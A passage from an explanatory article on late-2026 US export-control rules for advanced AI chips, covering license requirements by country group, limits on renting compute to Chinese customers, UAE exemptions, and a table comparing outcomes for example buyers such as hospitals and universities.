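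Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the seller reports the sale. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026. Under the 2025 exception, an American bank's Singapore office would have shared one limit with the bank's other Tier 2 offices, while an independent Singapore hospital would have had its own limit. Now the bank's office can buy without a limit, but the hospital needs a license even for one chip.

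The new approach is also much harder on honest buyers in Malaysia and Brazil than the small-order exception would have been. It stops a shell company there from buying 1,699 H100s with only a certificate, but it requires every hospital and university there to apply for a license too. Smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list, where a shell company that hides its real owner can order any number of chips without a license. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with new license requirements or import restrictions.

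### Small data centers with Chinese customers

If a buyer plans to rent out its chips, the rules that apply depend on more than its location. Before November 2026, a company outside China could generally rent computing power to Chinese customers without a license for the rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an opinion that BIS gave in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

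BIS now requires a license for chips if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with a parent there. That is 758 H100s or 222 B300s, less than half the annual limit under the small-order exception. The requirement applies everywhere, so a Kenyan company that bought 800 H100s and rented them all to a Chinese software company would need a license. Under section 740.29, the same arrangement could have gone ahead without one unless Part 744 prohibited it.

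The limit also applies after purchase. If a data center operator buys chips for local customers and then rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the change. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts are exempt.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one. The small-order exception had no such test for independent owners who ran their chips together. Now BIS would count their data centers together, despite the separate ownership, if the sites worked as a unit for a Chinese customer.

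The customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, keeping each rental below the threshold. Training one model across these sites would be difficult without fast links between them. The customer could more easily use the chips to run finished models or train several smaller ones. At the 40 percent efficiency used earlier, 758 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so the threshold is well below what one of the largest training runs would need.

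### Countries in groups D:1 and D:4

A university in Jordan, which is in group D:4, needs a license to receive even one H100, as does a university in Kazakhstan, which is in D:1. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores the requirements that applied to these groups before the diffusion rule. The requirements still do not apply to countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, such as Israel.

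The repeal has made it moot whether section 740.2 prevented sellers from using the small-order exception in these countries. Buyers there have lost a valuable exception they never had a chance to rely on if the omission from that section was a mistake, but are in much the same position as before if it was deliberate. Either way, hospitals seeking licenses no longer compete with large data centers for space under a country cap.

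### The United Arab Emirates

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates from group D:4 to A:5. This would normally have exempted them from the license requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for most buyers there and named the organizations that could receive advanced chips without a license.

Government agencies are exempt, as are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, are exempt until 6 April 2027. Under the July rule in the Federal Register, they will then have to apply again unless they have become US companies. BIS does not mention the Emirates in its summary of the November rule, so these terms presumably still apply.

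A private hospital in Dubai that wants two servers with 16 chips in total must get a license or ask BIS to add it to the approved list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. If approved, the hospital could buy more chips without applying each time, but a single purchase of two servers may not justify the work.

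Public institutions face a version of the ownership problem in section 740.29. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. A hospital that a ministry runs directly may qualify, but one that the state owns through a company does not. A university does not qualify just because the government funds its research.

BIS expected the change to save only about 50 license applications a year, including applications for goods other than chips, so the benefit to small buyers was limited. Under the exemption, an approved company in the Emirates can receive any number of chips, while a buyer that BIS has not approved needs a license for even one. The small-order exception depended instead on how many chips a buyer received, and BIS did not need to know much about the buyer.

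The table shows how these rules apply to several buyers that each want two servers with eight H100s. It assumes that no buyer has a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country unless stated, and that Part 744 does not prohibit the sale.

| Buyer | Under section 740.29, as BIS wrote it | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private hospital in Chile | Certificate and notice | No license |
| Private hospital in Brazil | Certificate and notice | License |
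| Singapore office of an American bank | Certificate and notice, with one limit for the whole bank | No license, but seller reports the sale |
| University in Jordan | Unclear because of section 740.2 | License |
| Private hospital in Dubai | Unclear because of section 740.2 | License or approval from BIS |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Not eligible | License |

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Hospitals and universities in the five newly restricted countries could use them to ask for a small-order exemption, perhaps with a lower limit and the ownership checks that the 2025 version lacked.
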